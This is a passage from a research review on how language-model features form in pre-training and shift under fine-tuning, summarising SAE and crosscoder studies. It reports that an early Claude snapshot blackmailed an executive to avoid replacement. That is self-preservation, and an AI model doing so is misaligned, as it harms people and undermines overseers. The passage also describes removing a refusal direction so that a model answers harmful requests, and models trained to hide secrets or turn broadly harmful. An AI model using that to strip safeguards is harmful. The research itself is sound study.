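| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for grammatical classes replace detectors for particular fragments and words. However, these numbers measure only how useful a feature is for one task. The model may already have had a preposition feature at 4 billion tokens but not yet used it for agreement, in which case later training changed how the model used the feature.

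BLOOM, a model trained on many languages, showed a similar trend. After 6 billion tokens of training, it had a detector for main verbs that worked only in English. Later, more of the important features worked in several languages. Even at the end of training, Hindi shared few features with the other languages, and most of those were for punctuation.

Researchers disagree about how suddenly features form. Xu and colleagues found that features mostly form gradually, while Ge and colleagues found both gradual and abrupt cases. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report that semantic features emerge at clear thresholds in training time and model size.

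### Why predicting the next token produces features

Nobody tells a model during pre-training what a plural noun is, but it would still form a feature for one because the feature helps it predict the next word. One example, from a set that Ge and colleagues used, is "The teachers near the desk are". Suppose that only "is" or "are" can come after "desk", and that singular and plural subjects are equally common. A model that uses only the word "desk" can do no better than give each verb a probability of 50%, for an average loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 nats. A model that gives the correct verb a probability of 90% has a loss of only 0.11 nats. The correct verb depends on whether the subject is "teacher" or "teachers", so the model has to carry that information past "near the desk" to reach the lower loss.

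The gradient shows how training brings this about. Let h be the final vector in the residual stream, p the probability of "are", and e the token vectors. Ignoring the final normalisation, the gradient of the loss with respect to h is

−(1 − p)(e_are − e_is) if "are" is correct, and p(e_are − e_is) if "is" is correct.

Training moves h against the gradient, toward e_are − e_is for plural subjects and in the opposite direction for singular ones. At p = 0.5 the two pushes are equally strong and cancel on average unless the weights make the movement depend on the subject, so training pushes the weights toward doing this. Backpropagation passes the same signal to earlier layers, where a plural feature can form at the word "teachers". Once the model gives the correct verb a probability of 90%, the push is only a fifth as strong as at p = 0.5, so the feature changes more slowly.

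In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found the features we would expect from this account. Two latents for plural nouns formed first, one of them specialised for subjects. The model later formed latents that mark phrases like "near the desk" and the places where they end. Removing a few dozen of the most important latents destroyed the model's ability to choose the verb, and keeping only those latents largely preserved it.

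Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tested the link between loss and features more generally. They fitted probes for 12 properties, such as part of speech and type of named entity, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They then measured what share of the loss gradient lay in each probe's subspace and scored it against the share expected for a random subspace. For example, in a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random subspace of 10 dimensions would get 1% on average, so a share of 4% is four times as large and scores log₂ 4 = 2. Their measure, Concept Energy, is this score minus the score of a control probe trained on random labels.

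The first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's accuracy for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. We would expect this order if the loss drives these features to form, though the timing alone can't prove this. For the grammatical and semantic properties, whose accuracy measure also subtracts the control's score, the peak mostly fell between steps 64 and 1,000.

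### Directions keep turning

A feature's direction keeps changing after the feature appears. Ge and colleagues found that most features turn sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier directions. They then rotate slowly, and their directions at the end of training still resemble those just after the turn. Xu and colleagues found that a feature's direction kept drifting after its meaning had settled, and stabilised only late in training.

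Stecher and colleagues made the most direct comparison of meaning and direction. They identified "carriers", latents that they could match through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, and found 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. At step 1,000 the carriers already fired on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were close to unrelated to the final ones. Putting the step-1,000 directions back into the finished Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.96 nats, while removing the carriers altogether raised it by 0.90. The final model's later layers evidently could not use the old directions.

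A carrier's firing pattern suggests that it is the same feature at step 143,000 as it was at step 1,000, but its change in direction suggests otherwise. The turn of nearly 90 degrees is closer to building than to reweighting, even though the model represents the same property before and after. The slower rotation that follows doesn't fit either category.

Some of this movement may be a harmless rotation of the whole space, which none of the three studies subtracts. Still, rotation is evidently normal during pre-training, so some rotation of a feature's direction during fine-tuning would not by itself show that fine-tuning works differently. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning rotates the carriers' directions but leaves their firing patterns intact, though they have not tested this.

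### Building and reweighting late in pre-training

Much of the change late in pre-training is reweighting of existing features. When the coefficient is shared, the length of a crosscoder direction measures a feature's strength, and these lengths continue to rise and fall after the features form. In the agreement task, three latents in Pythia-160M each made the largest contribution at different points in training. The "woman" latent in Pythia-1B lost most of its relative importance and then regained some of it. Concept Energy for token frequency peaked early in one layer of Pythia-1B and later rose again.

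The model also continues to build. Ge and colleagues found features that appeared only late in training, and Bayazit and colleagues found new ones after accuracy on the agreement task had stopped improving. Stecher and colleagues report that the rate at which new latents appear falls about 40-fold over the first 1,000 steps and another tenfold over the rest of training. But the rest of training is 142 times as long. A rate 40 to 400 times lower would still produce somewhere between a third and three and a half times as many new latents as the first 1,000 steps did. (Some of these would be matching errors, because a latent whose correlation dips to 0.49 counts as one death and one birth.)

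Stecher and colleagues argue that the first 1% of training largely fixes a "scaffold" of carriers and that the other 99% adjusts directions around it. By step 1,000, 73% of the carriers existed in Pythia-160M and 59% in Pythia-410M. But the definition of a carrier makes this result more likely, because it excludes any latent that first appeared after step 40,000.

Of the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M, 19 activate on things like broken characters and fragments of Chinese text, or have no clear meaning. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with a wide margin of error, while removing the other 32 had almost no effect. This is decent evidence for an early backbone that handles text encoding, but weak evidence for one made of concepts.

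These studies therefore support the first premise for grammar, repetition and some topics. They did not test for features of an assistant, such as refusal or emotional tone. They also provide no evidence that features stop forming at the end of pre-training. The pace changes most at around 1% of the run, and after that the model continues both to form new features and to reweight existing ones.

### How much depends on the dictionary

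A dictionary can create a pattern in the history of features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports an example from crosscoders trained on the output weights of Pythia-1B, the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores. When the dictionary included checkpoints from near the start of training, 24.1% of features peaked early and then decayed. In a second dictionary, trained on the same model's checkpoints from step 256 onward, the share was 0.02%. The missing steps do not explain the difference, because the share in the first dictionary was still 25.4% when measured only from step 256 onward.

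One reason is that many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for a linear autoencoder with directions at right angles. If W holds the directions and Q is any rotation, the dictionary WQ gives exactly the same reconstructions, because WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. After a 45-degree rotation, a text that had coefficients of 1 and 0 on two latents has 0.71 and −0.71. The sparsity penalty in an SAE would be lower for the first version, since its coefficients are smaller in total. But which dictionary has the lower penalty overall depends on which features tend to occur together in the training data, and a crosscoder's training data depend on the choice of checkpoints.

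With inherited dictionaries, a latent that keeps its number from one checkpoint to the next might be stable partly because of its starting point. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Xu and colleagues ran a control for this and concluded that the convergence they saw comes from the model rather than the starting point.

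A model also does not necessarily use every feature that a dictionary finds. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) decomposed the activations of seven models at eight checkpoints each, using older factorisation methods instead of SAEs. Their selection procedure kept 73.0% of the components when the goal was to reconstruct the activations, but only 6.6% when it was to preserve the model's predictions, with a loss of 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. Counting new latents may therefore be a poor way to tell when a model gains features that affect its output.

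The models in the four feature-tracking studies are also small, the largest being Pythia-6.9B. Training a crosscoder takes more compute with every checkpoint added, and Xu and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 released no intermediate checkpoints. However, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from step 0 onward. The finding that features emerge at step 1,000 may not hold for a model of that size, trained on trillions of tokens.

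### Mid-training and continued pre-training

Two kinds of training blur the boundary between pre-training and fine-tuning, which the common claim assumes is clear. Both use the pre-training objective, but on data that developers have chosen for a purpose.

In continued pre-training, developers train a finished model further on a new domain or on longer texts. This tends to make the model worse at what it could do before. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) reports that mixing in 25% of the original kind of data reduced this forgetting by about 70%, but also reduced the improvement in the new domain by about 6%.

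Mid-training, which Olmo 3 went through, is a similar stage that developers include in making the base model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its usual size as 100 to 500 billion tokens. Mid-training has the same objective as pre-training but, like fine-tuning, uses a smaller, selected set of data.

Judging by the weights, mid-training seems to change a model more than post-training does. *PRISM* (2026) reports that mid-training changes more than 90% of a model's parameters, compared with about 5% for the reinforcement learning that follows. Reinforcement learning also left the overall geometry of the activations almost unchanged, with a similarity above 0.998, while the effect of mid-training varied from model to model. The difference in weight changes fits Wang's finding that further pre-training on code or mathematics moved Qwen2.5's weights much further than ordinary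 post-training moved those of other models. But neither comparison can show whether mid-training built new features or reweighted existing ones.

There is some evidence that mid-training makes some of the changes that fine-tuning would otherwise make. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) compared small models with and without mid-training on code. The final layer of the mid-trained models changed less during fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models ended up similar with or without mid-training.

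Mid-training seems to matter more for reasoning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar tasks, with the same total compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which the same reinforcement learning recipe worked well on Qwen, whose mid-training was rich in reasoning, and failed on Llama, which had no such stage. It concludes that mid-training teaches habits such as checking and backtracking, which reinforcement learning then strengthens.

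*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that after mid-training on 20 billion tokens, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's gradients on difficult mathematics problems became more similar to its gradients on other problems. The paper interprets this as a sign that mid-training reshaped the model's representations, although similar gradients are only indirect evidence of that.

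Suppose a feature for backtracking is present in the base model and fires more strongly after reinforcement learning. If it first appeared during mid-training, a relatively small amount of chosen data was enough to build it, although people commonly claim that fine-tuning cannot build features this way. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to look for the feature both at the end of general pre-training and in the released base model. They can do this with Olmo 3 because both sets of weights are public.

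## Comparing a model's feature dictionary before and after fine-tuning

Premise 2 is that the base model's feature directions survive fine-tuning, and premise 4 is that fine-tuning adds nothing important. SAEs are too unstable to test these premises by training one SAE on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model, then matching their latents. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which SAEs trained on identical data shared only about 30% of their features. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same unchanged model would therefore make most of its features seem new.

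To get around this, researchers can apply one model's SAE to the other model or train a single dictionary on both.

### Applying a base model's SAE to its chat version

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of three base models and their chat versions. They replaced the chat model's activations with reconstructions from the base model's SAE and measured how much worse the chat model became at predicting the next token. In Mistral-7B, the chat model's loss was 1.70 nats with nothing replaced, 1.78 with its own SAE and 1.80 with the base model's. Setting the activations to zero raised the loss to 10.37. The result for a small Qwen model was similar.

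This is good evidence for premise 2, because a dictionary of directions the chat model no longer used would have done far more damage. But the base SAE explained less of the variance in the chat model's activations than the chat model's own SAE did (61% versus 69%), and it used more latents per token (126 versus 101).

There were two exceptions. The SAEs failed on tokens with extremely long activation vectors, such as the marker at the start of a text. These make up fewer than 1% of tokens, and Kissane and colleagues left them out of most tests. In the first version of Gemma 2B, the base SAE did not transfer to the chat model, raising its loss from 3.13 to 10.12. That version's base and chat models have unusually different weights.

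The problem with the long vectors was easy to fix. After further training on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, the Mistral base SAE was about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) uses this kind of retraining to compare models by tracking how the dictionary changes.

Transfer is much weaker evidence for premise 4. The Mistral dictionary has 131,027 latents in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so it can approximate many new directions by adding up old ones. The reconstruction could also miss a feature that fires on one token in a thousand, and the average loss would hardly change. Kissane and colleagues themselves asked why chat models refuse requests and base models do not, if the two are so similar inside.

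In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose that the features stay the same after fine-tuning but fire on different texts. They trained SAEs at three depths in six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to conversations, still in the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text, and changing the text and the model together would have made it look like an effect of fine-tuning.

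They then looked at tokens of ordinary text where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which was 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, latents active in both models made up 10–50% of those active in either. Since the SAE keeps 100 latents per token, roughly 18 to 67 of the 100 were the same. The reconstruction error was 30–70% of the squared distance between the two models' activations.

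Galichin and colleagues take this as confirmation that fine-tuning reallocates existing features. The result fits that view, but the tokens were chosen because their activations differed, so some turnover was inevitable. The error is also 30–70% as large as the change itself, so much of the change could lie in directions that the base dictionary lacks.

Their experiment on refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more convincing. Earlier work had found that one direction, the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, controls whether a chat model refuses. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction from latents of the base SAE. They chose the 64 latents whose activation rose most on harmful instructions, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's.

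| | Latents chosen in the chat model | Latents chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the true refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the rebuilt direction | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |

Without any intervention, all responses to harmful requests were safe. Removing the true direction had about the same effect as removing the one rebuilt from the chat model's latents. Only five latents were in both sets. The latents that control refusal in the chat model evidently exist in the base model's dictionary but mostly respond to something other than harmful requests there, which this report calls a changed firing condition.

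However, a cosine of 0.51 means the rebuilt direction captures only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rebuilt direction is also a weighted sum of 64 old directions. If the chat model's later layers use that sum as a single feature, and the base model's never did, then fine-tuning has created a new feature by combining old ones. Galichin and colleagues intervened only on the chat model, so their experiment can't rule this out.

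### Why activations can stay similar while latents change

A comparison of raw activations can give a very different impression from a comparison of latents. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. Each training set had 2,000 examples, except for tool calling, which had 50. Chopra ran the original and fine-tuned copies on the same held-out texts and passed both sets of activations through an SAE trained on the original. Here are the average cosine similarities at the end of training, for an early and a late layer out of 26:

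| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Both sets of numbers can be right. For one thing, a cosine of 0.96 is less close than it sounds. If two vectors both have length 10, the distance between them is

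10 × √(2 − 2 × 0.96) ≈ 2.8,

which is more than a quarter of their length. A displacement of that size is enough to push many latents across their thresholds.

The SAE in this experiment sets a latent to zero if its value is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves the value unchanged. Suppose two latents have directions at right angles and thresholds of 1, and fine-tuning changes their values before thresholding from (1.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.1). The activation vectors before and after fine-tuning have a cosine similarity of 0.98. But after thresholding, the latents change from (1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

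The SAE also subtracts a constant vector before it computes the latents, which can matter even without thresholds. Suppose each vector of length 10 has a component of length 9 that is the same on every text. The remaining component, at right angles to it, has length √(100 − 81) ≈ 4.4. The displacement of 2.8 is much larger relative to 4.4 than to 10, so the cosine similarity of the parts that vary is only about 0.79.

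High similarity between raw activations is poor evidence that the features are unchanged. Nor does low similarity between latents reliably indicate important changes, since a latent whose activation moves from 0.9 to 1.1 may make little difference to the model. We can't tell from either measure whether fine-tuning created new features, because a frozen dictionary can only represent a new direction using old ones.

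Chopra's experiment also provides little evidence about how a base model becomes an assistant. It started with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, so it measures the effects of further SFT on a model that had already been through post-training.

Chopra also concludes that safety training is unusual in mainly disrupting early layers, because 30 latents switched on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But Chopra selected up to ten latents for each direction of change that stood out statistically, and there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The three-to-one ratio therefore reflects the number of directions rather than the number of latents disrupted. Similarly, the finding that 40% of the affected latents at layer 22 after MultiNLI training concerned computer code is based on about four latents out of ten.

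We also need to know how much the latents would differ between two runs of the same training. Chen and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-1.7B, which they fine-tuned with LoRA on 900 examples of function calling. They applied base-model SAEs to layers 14 and 22 and listed the 10,000 pairs of latents, one from each layer, that fired together most strongly on 500 texts. They measured the difference between two models' lists as the share of all listed pairs that appeared in only one list.

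The feature lists of the base model and a fine-tuned model differed by about 6%. Those of two models fine-tuned in the same way with different random seeds differed by 3.4–3.8%, so the difference between reruns was more than half as large as the apparent effect of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning still had a real effect, because every fine-tuned model was further from the base model than from any other fine-tuned model. The same was true for Llama 3.1 8B. A light form of reinforcement learning, however, changed the list no more than its own reruns differed from each other.

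Chen and colleagues could also detect the effect of SFT when they replaced the trained SAE with a random dictionary. The test is evidently sensitive to changes in the activations in general, so it does not show that the latents involved are the model's own features.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids both the frozen dictionary and the problem of matching two dictionaries. The studies of pre-training used crosscoders to compare checkpoints, but Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them partly to compare two finished models. For a base model and its chat version, a latent's coefficient depends on the activations of both models on the same text:

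fᵢ = ReLU(aᵢ(base) · x(base) + aᵢ(chat) · x(chat) + bᵢ).

As with checkpoints, each latent has a separate direction in each model, dᵢ(base) and dᵢ(chat). The crosscoder uses these directions to reconstruct the two models' activations as x̂(base) and x̂(chat).

Training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on the coefficients,

‖x(base) − x̂(base)‖² + ‖x(chat) − x̂(chat)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖).

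As before, the penalty should shrink a latent's direction to zero in a model that lacks the feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, which studied the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, measures this with a relative norm that it credits to Lindsey and colleagues:

Δᵢ = ½ [1 + (‖dᵢ(chat)‖ − ‖dᵢ(base)‖) / max(‖dᵢ(chat)‖, ‖dᵢ(base)‖)].

The value is 0 for a latent that only the base model uses, 0.5 for one with equally long directions in both models, and 1 for one that only the chat model uses. The researchers called latents with values from 0.9 to 1 "chat-only" and those from 0.4 to 0.6 "shared". A chat-only latent can therefore still have a direction in the base model, up to a fifth as long as its direction in the chat model.

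Activation vectors are longer overall in the chat version of Gemma, so even the shared latents tend to have values slightly above 0.5. If every chat direction were 10% longer than its base counterpart, these values would all be about 0.55. Normalisation would largely cancel such a uniform change in strength.

A rotated feature should also be easy to recognise. It fires on the same texts in both models but along different directions, so one latent can represent it with two directions that have about the same length and a low cosine similarity. But Lindsey and colleagues warned that their results on comparing models were "very preliminary" and that the method produced many features they didn't understand.

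### How a crosscoder can invent new features

In the Gemma experiment, a crosscoder trained with the penalty above produced 3,176 chat-only latents in the middle layer, many of which were hard to interpret. The researchers found two ways the penalty can make an old feature look new.

The first is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.2 to the base model's, with a penalty weight λ of 0.5. Representing the base model's part in full would add a penalty of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while leaving it out adds an error of only 0.2² = 0.04. Leaving it out also gives a lower loss than representing it in part. The latent then has a relative norm of 1 and looks as if fine-tuning created it, although fine-tuning only made the feature five times stronger.

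The second is latent decoupling, in which the dictionary splits a shared feature into two latents. If the feature has length 1 in both models, the penalty for a single shared latent is λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ. The penalty for using one latent that exists only in the base model and another that exists only in the chat model is also λ + λ = 2λ. Both options give the same reconstructions, so training does not favor the shared latent. The researchers found such pairs in the trained crosscoder, with a cosine similarity of 1 between the two latents' directions.

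Lindsey and colleagues had considered a different penalty, based on the length of the two directions joined into one vector. In this example, the penalty would be about 1.4λ for the shared latent and still 2λ for the pair, so it would favour sharing. That could also hide real differences. They preferred the sum of the lengths for finding features specific to one model.

To find the false cases, the Gemma researchers developed a check called Latent Scaling. It takes a latent's direction in the chat model and asks how much of it the base model's activations contain when the latent fires. Over all texts t, it finds the number β that minimises

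Σ ‖β fᵢ(t)dᵢ(chat) − x(base, t)‖².

It does the same for the chat model's activations and divides the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the example of complete shrinkage, the ratio would be 0.2, revealing the part the crosscoder had dropped. The researchers also applied the check separately to the base model's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error, which let them distinguish the two problems. A high ratio in the error indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio in the reconstruction indicates decoupling.

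Most of the 3,176 latents failed the check. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on the lengths of directions and so removes the pressure that causes shrinkage. BatchTopK ranks latents by fᵢ(‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖) and keeps only the strongest in each batch, here an average of 100 per text position. This also discourages decoupling, because a split feature takes up two of those places. For a fair comparison, the researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms from the new crosscoder. More of these passed the check than in the first crosscoder, at every threshold they tried.

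This matters for premise 4 because anyone who just counted the chat-only latents in the first crosscoder would have concluded that chat training built thousands of features in one layer, even though most of them were also in the base model.

### What the chat-only latents do

Many of the remaining latents have clear meanings. One fires on questions about the model's own feelings and experiences, with a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Another fires when the user states something false. Several concern refusal, with different triggers. For example, one fires on an insulting generalisation about French people but not on a request for instructions to build a bomb.

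To test whether such latents matter, the researchers ran 512 conversations through the base model up to the middle layer, added latents along their chat directions, and passed the result through the chat model's upper layers. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same, to measure how far the resulting predictions were from the real chat model's. Replacing the base contributions of all latents with their chat contributions reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over tokens 2 to 10, where the two models differ most.

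With BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 latents with the higher relative norms reduced the divergence over those early tokens by 50%, and the other half reduced it by only 6%. So the latents most specific to the chat model account for much of the difference at the start of a response, which determines whether the model refuses and what form its answer takes. The dictionary captures less of the difference later in the response. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it did reconstruct, so these latents do not fully describe what chat training changed.

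The experiment also isn't a clean test of whether fine-tuning builds new directions. Each latent's coefficient comes from an encoder that sees the chat model's activations, so the experiment both supplies a direction to the base model and sets when the direction is applied. If the base model already had the right direction but never used it on harmful requests, adding the latent would reduce the divergence just as much.

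About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. When the researchers copied the chat model's activations into the base model at these tokens alone, the divergence was equal to or slightly lower than when they used the more chat-specific half of the latents. Template tokens are presumably rare or absent in most pre-training text, so a feature that fires on them is likely to look new. It could be a new summary of the conversation that chat training taught the model to store at those tokens, or an old feature, such as "this request is dangerous", that attention now copies to a new position.

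*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* acknowledges this limit. Its method cannot distinguish a latent that chat training created from an existing one whose activation pattern shifted. The reason is again the shared coefficient. Suppose a refusal feature along the direction w fires in both models on stories about people refusing, but fires on harmful requests only in the chat model. The crosscoder would then probably use a shared latent for the stories and a chat-only latent for the requests, both along w.

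Latent Scaling wouldn't detect this. Texts where fᵢ(t) is zero have no effect on β, so β doesn't reflect how the base model uses the direction on those texts. The chat-only latent would pass even though fine-tuning only changed when an old feature fires. If decoupling splits a feature that has rotated, the chat-only half can also pass, because the base model's activations contain little along the new direction.

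A better test would check whether the base model uses each chat-only direction on any text. Galichin and colleagues' refusal experiment comes closer to this, since every direction in it comes from a dictionary of the base model. The Gemma results show that chat training made some directions active in new places and that this affects the output, but they don't show whether premise 4 is true.

### Looking for small changes

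Many studies test methods on deliberately altered models. Researchers fine-tune a model on, say, false facts about baking, so they know what a method should find. Crosscoders often fail on these models, even with BatchTopK.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Delta-Crosscoder*. If a new feature of length 1 fires on one token in 1,000, and only in the fine-tuned model, leaving it out raises the average error by 0.001. Leaving out a shared feature of the same length that fires on one token in 100 raises the error by 0.01 in each model, or 0.02 in total, which is 20 times as much. When the dictionary has room for only one of them, training therefore favors the shared feature. This may also explain the finding in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on several unrelated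 things. A latent that helps reconstruct only one model has to fire more often to be worth including.

Kassem and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss for the difference between the two models' activations, Δ = x(fine-tuned) − x(base). They reserved 20% of the latents for shared features and allowed only the other 80% to predict the difference:

‖Δ − Σ fᵢ(dᵢ(fine-tuned) − dᵢ(base))‖², summing over the non-shared latents only.

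An unchanged feature cancels out of Δ, so it no longer competes with a small change. To make the changes easier to find, both models were also run on responses that each had written to general prompts.

They tested this on ten altered models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, including models trained on false facts, on narrowly harmful advice that made them misbehave more widely, on a game of hiding a secret word, and on number sequences that gave a model a preference for cats. In every setting, they examined only the top three latents in each model and found latents that changed the trained behaviour when used for steering. Earlier crosscoders found none with comparable effects. In the model with false beliefs about an abortion vote, for example, one of the strongest latents fired on words such as "Kansas", "percent" and "turnout".

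But the design cannot show that these latents are new, because it prevents the shared latents from accounting for any of the difference. Even if fine-tuning only doubled the strength of an old feature, a non-shared latent would have to account for the change. Kassem and colleagues' method also includes a more informative test, which is to steer the base model. If a direction produces the behaviour there too, the base model's later layers already responded to it, which is half of what it means for a model to use a direction. They cite earlier evidence that, in models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, the directions that control the behaviour exist both before and after fine-tuning, but only the fine-tuned model activates them reliably.

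### Narrow training leaves traces on unrelated text

A much simpler method works just as well on these altered models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. These averages contained clear traces of the fine-tuning, even though the text had nothing to do with it.

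The activation difference was easy to interpret. When it was inserted into a prompt that makes the model name what an activation represents, 20–80% of the top tokens at the best position were relevant to the training data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these tokens included "Culinary" and the Korean word for "science". Steering with the difference made the model write text similar to its training data. For example, a request for a joke could produce a guide to baking cakes.

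Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model's training had been about. The agent identified the general topic for 91% of the models using five test prompts. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing "baking" all the time instead of only when it is relevant. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the trace with the base model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse, as the explanation implies. Predictions on ordinary text improved for a Qwen and a Llama model but became slightly worse for Gemma 3 1B. Swapping other directions in Gemma had a similar effect, so that result is hard to interpret.

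Of the five kinds of change, this looks like a changed firing condition, with the concept now active on every text. The model decodes the trace into familiar words such as "culinary", which suggests that the trace overlaps with an old feature, but Minder and colleagues did not test whether the base model already used the same direction.

Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. Adding just one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it substantially, and with equal numbers the agents could no longer reliably identify the topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the Llama model, whose trace vanished at the lowest ratio.

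Broad chat training, by contrast, left minimal or no traces that the method could detect, so results from narrow fine-tuning may not carry over to ordinary post-training. When the training data is narrow, a model can improve by shifting its activations in the same direction on every text, but no single direction would help across thousands of topics and tasks. A method that works on narrowly fine-tuned models may be detecting only this constant shift, and could miss the scattered changes from chat training. The shift is so strong that the agent still identified the topic when Minder and colleagues compared the narrowly trained chat model with the original base model, even though that difference also includes all of the model's chat training.

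The same problem affects the other single-task experiments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reproducible effect of SFT in their study might be a shift of this kind, because all 900 of their examples were about function calling. Chopra's four models also each learned one task, and a constant shift could push the same latents across their thresholds on many texts. That would considerably lower the similarity between latents, even if fine-tuning had done little more than permanently switch on a few existing features.

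## Existing features that fire more or less strongly after post-training

Premise 3 is that fine-tuning gives a model new behaviour by changing the strength, firing condition or readout of existing features. To test this, researchers can pick a concept that the base model already represents, measure it along one direction before and after post-training, and check whether the difference affects what the model writes. They have done at least part of this for emotions, truth, refusal and character traits.

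### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character experiences that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its residual-stream activations from the 50th token of each story onward. The vector for an emotion e is the average for its own stories minus the average for all emotions:

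vₑ = x̄ₑ − x̄.

They also removed from each vector the directions along which activations vary most on emotionally neutral text.

The vectors track a text's meaning, not just its wording. In one test, a user tells the model how many milligrams of Tylenol they have taken. As the dose rises from safe to life-threatening, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, the "afraid" vector activates more strongly and the "calm" vector less strongly.

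Steering shows that the vectors also affect behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In another test, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, reports that steering toward "desperate" raised this rate and steering toward "calm" lowered it.

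To find out what post-training changed, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the same prompts to the base model and the post-trained model. They took the activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, and computed its cosine similarity with each of the 171 vectors. Some prompts were neutral questions, and others were challenging, such as a message from a user who says they have stopped talking to most people because the model understands them better.

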